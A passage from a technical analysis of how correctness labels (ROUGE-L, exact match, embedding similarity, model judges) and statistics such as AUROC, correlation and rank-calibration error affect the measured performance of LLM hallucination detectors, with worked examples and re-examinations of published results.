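correlation = d × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(1 + d² × p(1 − p)).

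For the invented detector, d is 1. When 39% of the answers are correct, the correlation is 0.488 ÷ 1.113, or about 0.44. When 7.8% are correct, it is 0.268 ÷ 1.035, or about 0.26. Swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the result, so the correlation would also be about 0.26 for a model that got 92.2% of the answers right. A detector can therefore seem worse because its correlation fell, when the only change is that the model it checks has improved.

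Spearman correlation replaces both quantities with their ranks before computing the Pearson correlation. If no two answers have the same detector score, its value with labels follows directly from AUROC:

Spearman correlation = √3 × (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(p(1 − p)).

With binary correctness labels, Spearman correlation adds no information beyond AUROC and the share of correct answers. Even a perfect detector scores well below 1, reaching 0.87 when half the answers are correct and only 0.46 when 7.8% are.

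Pearson correlation also depends on the scale of the detector score. Chatterjee and colleagues use the logarithmic version of perplexity, which changes Pearson correlation but not AUROC or Spearman correlation. On the five cases with ROUGE-L labels, Pearson correlation is 0.31 with the logarithmic version and 0.34 with the exponential one.

#### Balancing the classes

Another way to deal with unequal classes is to sample the same number of answers from each. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) does this for each dataset when training and testing classifiers, with labels from either ROUGE-L or exact match. The chance level of PR-AUC is then always 0.5, and the class share no longer affects the correlation.

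Balancing the classes would shrink the dataset from 3,610 answers to about 560, because only 7.8% are correct. It also would not change the labels, so the "correct" half under exact match would still contain different answers from the "correct" half under ROUGE-L.

### AUROC beside Pearson correlation in *INSIDE*

Chen and colleagues report these LLaMA-7B results for their detectors, with AUROC from ROUGE-L labels first and Pearson correlation second.

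| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.683 / 0.204 | 0.600 / 0.102 | 0.747 / 0.301 | 0.836 / 0.544 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.736 / 0.306 | 0.709 / 0.300 | 0.737 / 0.298 | 0.832 / 0.540 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.778 / 0.435 | 0.764 / 0.440 | 0.759 / 0.306 | 0.840 / 0.556 |
| EigenScore | 0.808 / 0.508 | 0.812 / 0.535 | 0.771 / 0.383 | 0.829 / 0.574 |

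EigenScore has the highest AUROC and correlation on the first three datasets. On TriviaQA, it has the lowest AUROC of the four detectors but the highest correlation. Perplexity has an AUROC of 0.836 there, compared with 0.829 for EigenScore, and a correlation of 0.544, compared with 0.574. The same reversal occurs with LLaMA-13B, but with OPT-6.7B perplexity is higher on both statistics. The AUROC gap is small and has no error bars, so it is safest to treat the four detectors as about equally good on TriviaQA.

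When two detectors score the same answers, class balance can't explain why AUROC and Pearson correlation rank them differently, but the distribution of their scores might. TriviaQA answers are short, so a model's ten samples are often identical, and EigenScore then gives values close to −2.63. The order of scores within this cluster is nearly random but still affects AUROC, while such small differences barely change Pearson correlation.

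The disagreement is much larger for OPT-6.7B on Natural Questions. The energy score, a detector computed from the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities, has an AUROC of 0.586, against 0.743 for lexical similarity. But its correlation is higher, at 0.256 against 0.231.

The share of correct answers may explain some differences between datasets. Lexical similarity has almost the same AUROC on SQuAD (0.764) and Natural Questions (0.759), but its correlation is 0.440 on SQuAD and 0.306 on Natural Questions. We would expect this gap if LLaMA-7B got far fewer answers right on Natural Questions, where it had no passage to read.

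Chen and colleagues say they correlated the detector scores with the correctness measure, which is "usually defined as" the ROUGE score or semantic similarity. They also don't state which of the two they used, or whether they used raw scores or labels. The reversal on TriviaQA could therefore come partly from a change of correctness measure. A paper that reports a correlation should specify the correctness measure and whether it used raw scores or labels.

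### Doing without a threshold

Using raw scores instead of labels removes the threshold but leaves the rest of the correctness measure unchanged. Santilli and colleagues note that some other performance statistics, including the prediction-rejection ratio and the rank-calibration error, don't need labels either.

#### Prediction-rejection ratio

The prediction-rejection ratio measures how much the average correctness score improves when a system rejects the answers that the detector trusts least. In a common version, the researcher removes answers one at a time, starting with the highest detector score, and averages the correctness of those that remain. The area under the resulting curve is compared with two others, one for random rejection and one for an ideal detector that always removes the answer with the lowest correctness score:

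ratio = (detector's area − random area) ÷ (ideal area − random area).

A value of 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than random. Another version replaces rejected answers with perfect ones instead of removing them. With right-or-wrong labels, that version equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it gives the same information as AUROC.

The "ideal" detector is ideal only according to the correctness measure. Four answers from earlier examples have ROUGE-L scores of 0.67 ("electors"), 0.5 ("23 episodes"), 0.15 (the *Pride and Prejudice* sentence) and 0 ("britain"). Only "23 episodes" is wrong, but the ideal order rejects "britain" and the *Pride and Prejudice* sentence before it. A detector that rejected the wrong answer first and then followed the ideal order would get a ratio of only about 0.51.

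#### Rank-calibration

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, propose rank-calibration because they found that changing the correctness threshold could change which detector ranked best. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 11,322 TriviaQA questions with ROUGE-L as the correctness measure. One detector, the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, unadjusted for length, looked worse than the others at thresholds below 0.2 and was the best above 0.8.

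A detector is rank-calibrated if average correctness always falls as the detector score rises. The rank-calibration error measures departures from this:

1. Sort the answers by detector score and divide them into equally large bins.
2. Average the raw correctness scores in each bin.
3. For each bin, find the share of other bins with an equal or lower average detector score, and the share with equal or higher average correctness.
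4. Take the absolute difference between the two shares and average it over all bins.

Suppose five bins, from the lowest detector score to the highest, have average correctness of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The second and third bins are in the wrong order. Each is one place out of a possible four from its correct position, a difference of 0.25, and the other bins have no difference, so the error is 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1. A perfect order gives 0, and a random order gives about a third on average when there are many bins.

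Rank-calibration error ignores how far apart the bins are in average correctness. Bins averaging 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 give an error of 0, and so do bins averaging 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. If each answer is either right or wrong and answers in the same bin count as ties, AUROC is 0.90 in the first case and 0.52 in the second. Rank-calibration therefore can't replace AUROC as a measure of how well a detector separates right answers from wrong ones.

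Huang and colleagues also object that AUROC and similar statistics depend on how well the language model performs. Their example is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which tracks accuracy as a system rejects more answers. If nearly all answers are good, this area is high for any detector. The objection applies to PR-AUC as well, but much less to AUROC, which doesn't change just because the share of good answers does.

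Rank-calibration results also depend on the correctness measure. Huang and colleagues repeated their tests on Llama-2-7B-chat with several measures, including METEOR, a word-overlap measure that also matches synonyms and word stems. The table gives the rank-calibration error for two detectors, where lower is better. "Sequence probability" is the unadjusted detector described above, and "pairwise disagreement" is 1 minus the average agreement in meaning between sampled answers.

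| Dataset and detector | BERT similarity | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, sequence probability | 0.097 | 0.211 | 0.209 |
| NQ-Open, pairwise disagreement | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| SQuAD, sequence probability | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.064 |
| SQuAD, pairwise disagreement | 0.067 | 0.179 | 0.292 |
| TriviaQA, sequence probability | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| TriviaQA, pairwise disagreement | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.035 |

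On NQ-Open, switching from BERT similarity to ROUGE-L more than doubles the error for sequence probability and leaves pairwise disagreement unchanged. On SQuAD, the error rises far more for pairwise disagreement. These changes are several times larger than the variation between resampled datasets. On TriviaQA, sequence probability wins with BERT similarity and ROUGE-L but loses with METEOR, though the METEOR difference is small enough to be noise. Huang and colleagues had no human grades, so their results can't show which correctness measure gives the right ranking.

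## How labelling errors raise or lower AUROC

The effect of labelling errors on AUROC depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many. Errors unrelated to the detector score move AUROC towards 0.5 without changing how the detectors rank. If the errors are correlated with the score, they can raise or lower AUROC, and can even make a useless detector rank above a perfect one.

### Errors unrelated to the detector score

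Santilli and colleagues derive the first case in an appendix. The result depends on two properties of the correctness measure:

- a, the precision of acceptances, is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct.
- r, the precision of rejections, is the share of answers labelled hallucinated that really are wrong.

Because some labels are wrong, each pair of answers that AUROC compares belongs to one of four kinds.

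| Answer labelled correct is really | Answer labelled hallucinated is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the detector wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | a × r | true AUROC |
| wrong | right | (1 − a) × (1 − r) | 1 − true AUROC |
| right | right | a × (1 − r) | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − a) × r | 0.5 |

The last two rows are coin tosses because both answers belong to the same true class. Multiplying each share by its chance, adding up the rows and subtracting 0.5 gives

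measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + r − 1).

So the detector's lead over chance shrinks by the factor a + r − 1, which is the same for every detector. In the study of string matching on Natural Questions described under exact match, about 98% of acceptances and 65% of rejections were right, so the factor is 0.63. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.69. In the 200 Mistral answers that people graded for *The Illusion of Progress*, the precisions were about 0.91 and 0.40 for ROUGE-L and 0.97 and 0.74 for the model judge. The same detector would score 0.59 with ROUGE-L's labels and 0.71 with the judge's, if the errors were unrelated to its score. (That sample contains too many disputed answers, so both factors are probably too low for ordinary data.)

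The detectors stay in the same order as long as a + r is greater than 1, which only requires that accepted answers are right more often than rejected ones. But the gaps between detectors also shrink. With a factor of 0.31, a true gap of 0.05 becomes about 0.016, which sampling noise can easily hide.

Santilli and colleagues call the two precisions in the formula "TPR" and "TNR", but these names normally stand for the share of right answers that the measure accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Putting those shares into the formula gives a different result. Their main text also calls the measured AUROC "unbiased" in this case, but the appendix correctly describes it as biased towards 0.5, with only the ranking unbiased.

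Labelling errors are "unrelated" to the detector's scores if, among the right answers, the detector gives similar scores to those the measure accepts and those it rejects, and likewise among the wrong answers. The correlation between errors and scores over the whole dataset isn't enough to test this. For example, if a measure's only errors are wrong rejections, they all fall on right answers, which a good detector gives low scores. The errors can then correlate with low scores across the dataset even if they are unrelated to the scores among the right answers.

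*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that if the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class, the ranking with the highest AUROC on the corrupted labels also has the highest AUROC on the true ones. One can therefore train a classifier to maximise AUROC on corrupted labels without knowing how often they are wrong. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the result to some kinds of error whose probability varies from case to case.

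### Random flips when one class is small

Ielanskyi and colleagues give another formula, for labels that flip at random with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

This is the same as multiplying the lead over chance by 1 − 2p. Their main text states this result without conditions, but the derivation in their appendix assumes balanced classes. When half the answers are right, random flips make both precisions equal to 1 − p, and the two formulas agree. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reaches the same result, also for balanced data: e random errors among N answers shift AUROC by about (e ÷ N) × |2 × AUROC − 1|. Fifty errors in 1,000 labels would lower a detector's AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.77.

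Label errors distort AUROC more when the classes are unequal. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 answers are right and each label flips with probability 0.1. About 10 right answers will be labelled wrong, and about 90 wrong answers will be labelled correct. Half of the 180 answers labelled correct are then actually wrong, so a is 0.50. Of the 820 answers labelled wrong, 810 are wrong, so r is 0.99. The factor is 0.49, whereas the formula for balanced classes would give 0.8. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.65 instead of 0.74.

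The table gives the factor for other cases. It doesn't matter whether the smaller class contains the right answers or the wrong ones.

| True share of the smaller class | 5% of labels flipped | 10% flipped | 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

This matters for strong models on easy datasets. If a model gets 95% of the questions right and a judge mislabels a random 5% of its answers, about half of the answers labelled "hallucinated" will be correct. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.65 on that model and 0.77 on a weaker one that gets half the questions right. The detector would seem to perform worse on the stronger model, although only the labels had become less reliable.

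Random errors also make a single AUROC less stable. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC could reach 0.04 when one judge supplied the labels, about as large as many published differences between detectors. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges roughly halved it, and adding judges beyond about ten helped little. Averaging doesn't undo the shrinkage, because each judge's AUROC has already shrunk. Taking a majority vote on each label before computing the AUROC would reduce both the variation and the shrinkage, provided the judges don't all make the same mistakes.

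### Errors that follow the detector score

Ten hypothetical answers illustrate the other case. Six are right (three short, three long) and four are wrong (two short, two long). One detector measures only length and gives longer answers higher hallucination scores.

With true labels, there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Long wrong answers score higher than short right ones in 6 pairs, short wrong answers score lower than long right ones in another 6, and the remaining 12 pairs are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is therefore (6 + 12 ÷ 2) ÷ 24 = 0.5, as expected, because length is unrelated to correctness in this set.

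If the correctness measure rejects the three long right answers, as ROUGE-L might, the "correct" class keeps only the three short right answers, and the "hallucinated" class grows to seven, five of them long. Those five all score higher than the three short right answers, which gives 15 wins. The two short wrong answers tie with the three short right answers in 6 pairs, and each tie counts as half a win. The AUROC is (15 + 3) ÷ 21 = 0.86.

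Errors unrelated to the detector's scores could not have caused this change. All three acceptances and four of the seven rejections are correct, so the factor is 4/7, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.5 would have stayed there on average. The next table adds a detector that gives short answers higher scores and a perfect detector, which gives every wrong answer a score of 1 and every right answer a score of 0.

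| Detector | AUROC with true labels | AUROC when long right answers are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Longer is more suspicious | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Shorter is more suspicious | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The perfect detector has a lower AUROC than one that only counts words. The perfect detector's AUROC matches the formula for unrelated errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 4/7 = 0.79) because it treats all right answers alike. The two length detectors are equally useless, but the same three wrong labels give one a very high AUROC and the other a very low one.

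Mislabelling a small share of answers can visibly change AUROC. Suppose a detector gives random scores to 1,000 answers, half of them wrong. If 50 labels flip at random, its AUROC stays near 0.5. If the flips hit the 25 right answers with the highest scores and the 25 wrong answers with the lowest, AUROC rises to almost 0.60. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation* makes the general point that the worst case remains serious whatever the detector's quality, while the average case depends on it.

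#### Where the connection comes from

Unless a detector is trained on the benchmark's labels, it doesn't use them, and the correctness measure doesn't use the detector's scores. Santilli and colleagues therefore argue that any connection between the two must come from a shared bias, meaning something in the question or the answer that affects both. Length is their main example, but they also suggest rare words. An unusual word may have a low probability under the model, which raises the detector score. It is also less likely to appear in the reference answer, so a correct answer containing it is more likely to be marked wrong.

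They conclude that AUROC comes out too high if the measure tends to accept answers the detector rates as reliable, and too low if it tends to reject them. The second claim holds for any detector better than chance. The first is slightly too strong, because their argument only shows that AUROC is higher than it would be with unrelated errors, which themselves pull it towards 0.5. For example, unrelated errors might lower a detector's AUROC from a true value of 0.90 to 0.75, and a shared bias might then raise it to 0.80, which is still too low.

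Ielanskyi and colleagues have a second formula, for errors that depend on the answer, but it fails when the labels and the detector share a bias, which is the case that matters most here. The formula splits the pairs by whether each label is wrong. When only one label is wrong, it assumes "by symmetry" that the detector gives the answer labelled hallucinated the higher score half the time. The ten-answer example has nine such pairs, each with a long right answer labelled hallucinated and a short right answer labelled correct, and the length detector scores the long answer higher in all nine. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.64, but counting the pairs gives 0.86. They found almost no error when they checked the formula by simulation, but they used synthetic random data, which would probably not contain a shared bias.

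#### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers face this problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which 20% of patients have the disease. The older test detects half of them and gives no false positives, so its errors are one-sided, like those of exact match. The new test has a sensitivity of 80% (the share of sick patients it flags), and the published figures imply a specificity of 90% (the share of healthy patients it clears). The AUROC of a yes-or-no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.85 here.

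If the two tests miss patients independently, the new one appears to have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 82.2%, for an AUROC of 0.81, which matches the formula for unrelated errors. If they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test's apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, its apparent specificity to 84% and its AUROC to 0.90. The new test then looks better than it is because the two tests make some of the same errors.

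### A check on published figures

The formula can show whether a published AUROC is compatible with unrelated errors. A good test case is the set of Mistral's NQ-Open answers in which ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% and the model judge accepted 39.0%. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that EigenScore's AUROC on this set was 0.669 with the judge's labels and 0.873 with ROUGE-L's.

If we treat the judge's labels as true and assume, in ROUGE-L's favour, that all its acceptances are right, then a is 1. All the wrong answers, 61.0% of the total, are then among the 92.2% that ROUGE-L rejected, so r is 61.0 ÷ 92.2 = 0.66. Unrelated errors would lower the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.5 + 0.169 × 0.66 = 0.61. If some of the acceptances were wrong, it would be lower still.

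EigenScore's reported AUROC of 0.873 is far above that. The standard error is less than 0.02, so chance can't explain the gap. Even a perfect detector would reach only 0.83 with these labels if the labelling errors were unrelated to its score. EigenScore exceeded 0.83 because ROUGE-L's errors are correlated with EigenScore's scores.

Under the same assumptions, about a third of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled hallucinated are correct. For EigenScore to reach an overall AUROC of 0.873, it must have scored these correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than the answers ROUGE-L accepted in at least 62% of pairs. If the labelling errors were unrelated to EigenScore, the figure would be 50%. The most likely link is answer length, because EigenScore correlates closely with length and ROUGE-L penalises long answers.

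The judge also makes mistakes. If its error rates on the whole dataset matched those in the human study, and its errors were unrelated to EigenScore, the detector's true AUROC would be about 0.74 and about 54% of the answers would be right. The precision of ROUGE-L's rejections would drop to 0.50, but the expected AUROC under ROUGE-L would stay almost the same, at 0.62.

The next table repeats the calculation for semantic entropy, and for a setting where the prompt included five sample questions with short answers. In that setting, ROUGE-L labelled 63.7% of the answers correct and the judge labelled 69.4% correct.

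| Answers | Detector | Judge's labels | Highest value expected from unrelated errors | ROUGE-L labels, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NQ-Open, no sample questions | EigenScore | 0.669 | 0.61 | 0.873 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open, no sample questions | Semantic entropy | 0.729 | 0.65 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.1, TriviaQA, five sample questions | EigenScore | 0.762 | 0.72 | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.1, TriviaQA, five sample questions | Semantic entropy | 0.849 | 0.79 | 0.800 |

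For Llama on TriviaQA, labelling errors unrelated to the detectors' scores explain nearly all of the change in AUROC. Both detectors have a slightly lower AUROC with ROUGE-L than with the judge, and semantic entropy stays ahead. For Mistral on NQ-Open, both have a much higher AUROC with ROUGE-L, and their order reverses. ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 can therefore be tolerable for one set of answers and misleading for another.

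### Detectors scored with wrong labels on purpose

If labelling errors were random, the best detectors would lose the most AUROC, because they score furthest above chance. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) finds roughly this pattern with real judges. It ranks seven detectors by their AUROC on human labels, then rescores them using labels from automatic judges, which it groups into good, medium and bad by their F1 against the human labels. The middle detector lost less AUROC than the best one, and the worst barely changed or appeared to improve.

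The detectors' ranks also changed. Labels from judges with an F1 below 0.3 placed the worst of the seven detectors between second and fourth. Labelling errors unrelated to the detectors' errors would keep the order on average, so either these judges made some of the same errors as that detector, or their labels were so poor that all seven AUROCs were close to 0.5 and small differences decided the order.

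Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, went further and scored detectors with four deliberately wrong sets of labels. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers by three language models, each based on a source text that the model received with the question. An answer counts as hallucinated if the source text doesn't support it, and people judged this to be so for 35% of the answers. The wrong labels came from four procedures:

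- **Judge:** a commercial language model labels every answer.
- **Dissenting worker:** the researchers pick human annotators at random and use their labels wherever these differ from the final verdict.
- **Dissenting label:** they replace randomly chosen final verdicts with the label of someone who disagreed.
- **Random flip:** they reverse labels at random.

In each of the last three sets, 15% of the labels are wrong. The paper also gives a 15% error rate for the judge, but elsewhere reports the judge's accuracy as 74.9%, which means about 25% of its labels are wrong.

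The main results are accuracy and F1 rather than AUROC, and the table shows accuracy. The first detector, SelfCheckGPT, compares an answer with three further samples from a language model. The next three are model judges used as detectors, and the last is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on human labels.

| Detector | Human labels | Judge | Dissenting worker | Dissenting label | Random flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
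| SelfCheckGPT | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.710 | 0.692 | 0.578 |
| Plain judge | 0.749 | – | 0.724 | 0.707 | 0.664 |
| Judge with three examples | 0.738 | 0.930 | 0.716 | 0.684 | 0.656 |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 0.718 | 0.913 | 0.699 | 0.670 | 0.648 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.665 | 0.605 |

Shared bias is most extreme in the column of judge labels. The plain judge presumably produced these labels, since it has no entry in the column and its accuracy on human labels is exactly the 74.9% quoted for the judge's labels. The other two judges are variants of it with extra examples or an optimised prompt, and they repeat most of its mistakes. Their accuracy is about 19 points higher on the judge's labels than on human labels, while the two detectors of other kinds lose accuracy. The judge with the optimised prompt comes last of the five on human labels but beats SelfCheckGPT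 by almost 17 points on the judge's labels.

If a detector gives yes-or-no verdicts, its AUROC can be calculated from its accuracy, its F1 and the share of each class. For the judge with three examples, AUROC is 0.764 with human labels and works out at about 0.93 with the judge's labels. Labelling errors unrelated to the detector's errors, at the judge's level of precision, would have lowered it to about 0.63.

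Part of this effect would not show in F1 scores. With the judge's labels, SelfCheckGPT's F1 rose from 0.675 to 0.763 and the fine-tuned model's rose from 0.663 to 0.708, although accuracy fell for both. The judge flags about 47% of the answers, while people flag 35%, and F1 tends to rise when the class being detected grows.

If 15% of labels are flipped at random, a detector that was right 74.9% of the time should agree with 0.85 × 74.9% + 0.15 × 25.1%, or 67.4%, of the new labels. The plain judge scored 66.4%, and its two variants also came within about a point of their expected values. SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model fell much further. Both output a score instead of a verdict, and Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test set, so the threshold probably moved when the labels changed.

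Disagreements between human annotators lowered AUROC less than random label flips did at the same error rate. The researchers suspect that annotators disagree mainly about hard answers, which the detectors often get wrong as well. A wrong label on such an answer sometimes makes a detector's mistake look correct, whereas a random flip usually changes the label of an easy answer that the detector had classified correctly. The reference labels are uncertain too. For answers graded by three people, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was only 0.46.

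## The same detectors under exact match, ROUGE-L and embedding similarity

In *INSIDE*, Chen and colleagues evaluated the same detectors under all three automatic measures, so only the labels differ between the three sets of results. The experiment is dated, because it used LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, which Meta released in 2022 and 2023 and which were not tuned for conversation. Each model answered 7,983 questions from CoQA, 5,928 from SQuAD, 3,610 from Natural Questions and 9,960 from TriviaQA.

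Embedding similarity labels an answer correct when cosine similarity is above 0.9, and ROUGE-L does so when the score is above 0.5. Exact match is used only for LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B. Each cell below gives AUROC under embedding similarity, ROUGE-L and exact match, in that order.

| Model and detector | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, perplexity | 0.641 / 0.683 / 0.637 | 0.575 / 0.600 / 0.573 | 0.740 / 0.747 / 0.753 | 0.836 / 0.836 / 0.825 |
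| LLaMA-7B, length-normalised entropy | 0.687 / 0.736 / 0.707 | 0.701 / 0.709 / 0.721 | 0.728 / 0.737 / 0.756 | 0.834 / 0.832 / 0.834 |
| LLaMA-7B, lexical similarity | 0.748 / 0.778 / 0.761 | 0.749 / 0.764 / 0.769 | 0.738 / 0.759 / 0.758 | 0.826 / 0.840 / 0.818 |
| LLaMA-7B, EigenScore | 0.804 / 0.808 / 0.830 | 0.815 / 0.812 / 0.839 | 0.765 / 0.771 / 0.801 | 0.827 / 0.829 / 0.824 |
| OPT-6.7B, perplexity | 0.609 / 0.635 / 0.594 | 0.584 / 0.693 / 0.567 | 0.764 / 0.770 / 0.798 | 0.826 / 0.820 / 0.838 |
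| OPT-6.7B, length-normalised entropy | 0.614 / 0.654 / 0.617 | 0.655 / 0.663 / 0.652 | 0.740 / 0.761 / 0.781 | 0.798 / 0.800 / 0.813 |
| OPT-6.7B, lexical similarity | 0.712 / 0.740 / 0.718 | 0.728 / 0.740 / 0.727 | 0.715 / 0.743 / 0.732 | 0.782 / 0.797 / 0.793 |
| OPT-6.7B, EigenScore | 0.765 / 0.775 / 0.794 | 0.817 / 0.808 / 0.829 | 0.779 / 0.772 / 0.798 | 0.803 / 0.804 / 0.827 |

EigenScore has the highest AUROC on CoQA and SQuAD under every measure, beating lexical similarity by 3.0 to 10.2 points (one point is 0.01). The size of its lead depends on the measure. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, it beats perplexity by 12.5 points under ROUGE-L and 19.3 under exact match.

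On TriviaQA with LLaMA-7B, perplexity scores highest under embedding similarity, lexical similarity under ROUGE-L, and length-normalised entropy under exact match. The best detector under each measure leads by only 0.2 to 0.9 points. If about half the answers are right, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so most of these leads could be noise. Chen and colleagues' claim that perplexity performs best on TriviaQA holds for OPT-6.7B under all three measures, but for LLaMA-7B only under embedding similarity.

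The figure of 0.693 for perplexity under ROUGE-L, with OPT-6.7B on SQuAD, looks like a misprint. It is 11 to 13 points above perplexity's values under the other measures, while the other three detectors for the same model and dataset vary by about two points at most across the measures. A value of 0.593 would fit the pattern.

### Detectors that resemble the measure

Lexical similarity, which itself uses ROUGE-L, has a higher AUROC when ROUGE-L supplies the labels than when embedding similarity does. This holds for all three models on all four datasets, with an average gain of 2.0 points. EigenScore, which works with vectors, gains only 0.1 points.

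Perplexity and length-normalised entropy also gain under ROUGE-L, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation. But most of their gains come from CoQA and SQuAD. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, lexical similarity still gains 1.9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for perplexity and 0.5 for length-normalised entropy.

The pattern recurs with newer models. Chatterjee and colleagues tested their detector, HIDE, which measures how strongly a model's internal vectors for the question and the answer depend on each other. They judged the answers' correctness with ROUGE-L and embedding similarity, on three of the same datasets plus RACE, a set of English exam questions. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four datasets.

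| Model | Lexical similarity, embedding labels | Lexical similarity, ROUGE-L labels | HIDE, embedding labels | HIDE, ROUGE-L labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.686 | 0.707 | 0.694 | 0.691 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.714 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.681 | 0.695 | 0.728 | 0.726 |

With ROUGE-L labels, lexical similarity scores 1.4 to 2.0 points higher and HIDE scores slightly lower. For Llama-3.2-3B, this changes which of the two is better on average. For Llama-3-8B, HIDE still leads, but by 3.1 points instead of 4.7.

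The same study also suggests that the older AUROC values may not carry over to a new model and setup. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.836 on TriviaQA with LLaMA-7B, but only 0.382 with Llama-3-8B under embedding labels and 0.369 under ROUGE-L. Changing the model and setup lowered the AUROC by about 0.45, while switching from embedding labels to ROUGE-L lowered it by about 0.01.

*INSIDE* reports a larger reversal in an appendix that compares semantic entropy with SentenceSAR on CoQA. SentenceSAR computes uncertainty from the probabilities of the sampled answers and lowers it when a neural network scores the answers as similar in meaning. With LLaMA-7B, SentenceSAR beats semantic entropy by 5.5 points under embedding similarity (0.704 against 0.649) but loses by 2.4 under ROUGE-L (0.658 against 0.682). With LLaMA-13B, it wins by 6.1 points under embedding similarity and loses by 2.0 under ROUGE-L.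 The embedding similarity labels come from another similarity network, so SentenceSAR may well share some of their errors.

Chen and colleagues copied these figures from the paper that introduced SentenceSAR, whose embedding labels probably differed from theirs. The survey in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* lists another encoder for that paper, with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.9. A difference in labels might also explain why *INSIDE* gives EigenScore an AUROC of 0.719 in the appendix but 0.765 in the main table for OPT-6.7B on CoQA under embedding similarity. The ROUGE-L value is 0.775 in both.

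### Whether stricter labels help detectors

Chen and colleagues also varied the thresholds for LLaMA-7B on CoQA. The last column repeats the exact-match results for comparison.

| Detector | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Embedding above 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.9 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.637 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.637 |
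| Length-normalised entropy | 0.674 | 0.736 | 0.741 | 0.652 | 0.656 | 0.687 | 0.707 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.758 | 0.778 | 0.793 | 0.728 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.761 |
| EigenScore | 0.764 | 0.808 | 0.835 | 0.759 | 0.772 | 0.804 | 0.830 |

EigenScore stays first throughout and gains the most, 7.1 points, as the ROUGE-L threshold rises. But its lead over lexical similarity ranges from 0.6 to 6.9 points. At the 0.3 threshold that Kuhn and colleagues used, a reader would probably call the two detectors equal.

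In Chen and colleagues' results, switching from ROUGE-L above 0.5 to exact match, which is stricter for nearly every answer, raises AUROC in only 16 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and detector. Their conclusion from the sweep that detectors perform better under a rigorous correctness measure therefore does not hold as a general rule. EigenScore improves in seven cases out of eight, length-normalised entropy in five, perplexity in three and lexical similarity in one. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, EigenScore gains 2.2 points and the other three lose between 1.7 and 4.6.

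#### What happens to the near-misses

Raising the threshold changes the labels of near-misses, the answers that pass the lower threshold but fail the higher one, from correct to incorrect. AUROC compares correct answers with incorrect ones, so it stops comparing near-misses with the answers that fail both thresholds and starts comparing them with the answers that pass both.

Suppose there are 600 clearly accepted answers, 200 near-misses and 600 clearly rejected answers. The detector gives the rejected answer the higher score in 85% of pairs of a rejected and an accepted answer. It gives near-misses higher scores than accepted answers in 80% of pairs, but rejected answers higher scores than near-misses in only 55%. Then

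- AUROC at the lower threshold = 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.775
- AUROC at the higher threshold = 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.838

The increase is close to EigenScore's. It occurs because the detector scores near-misses more like rejected answers than accepted ones. This doesn't depend on whether the near-misses are true, so at least three explanations are possible.

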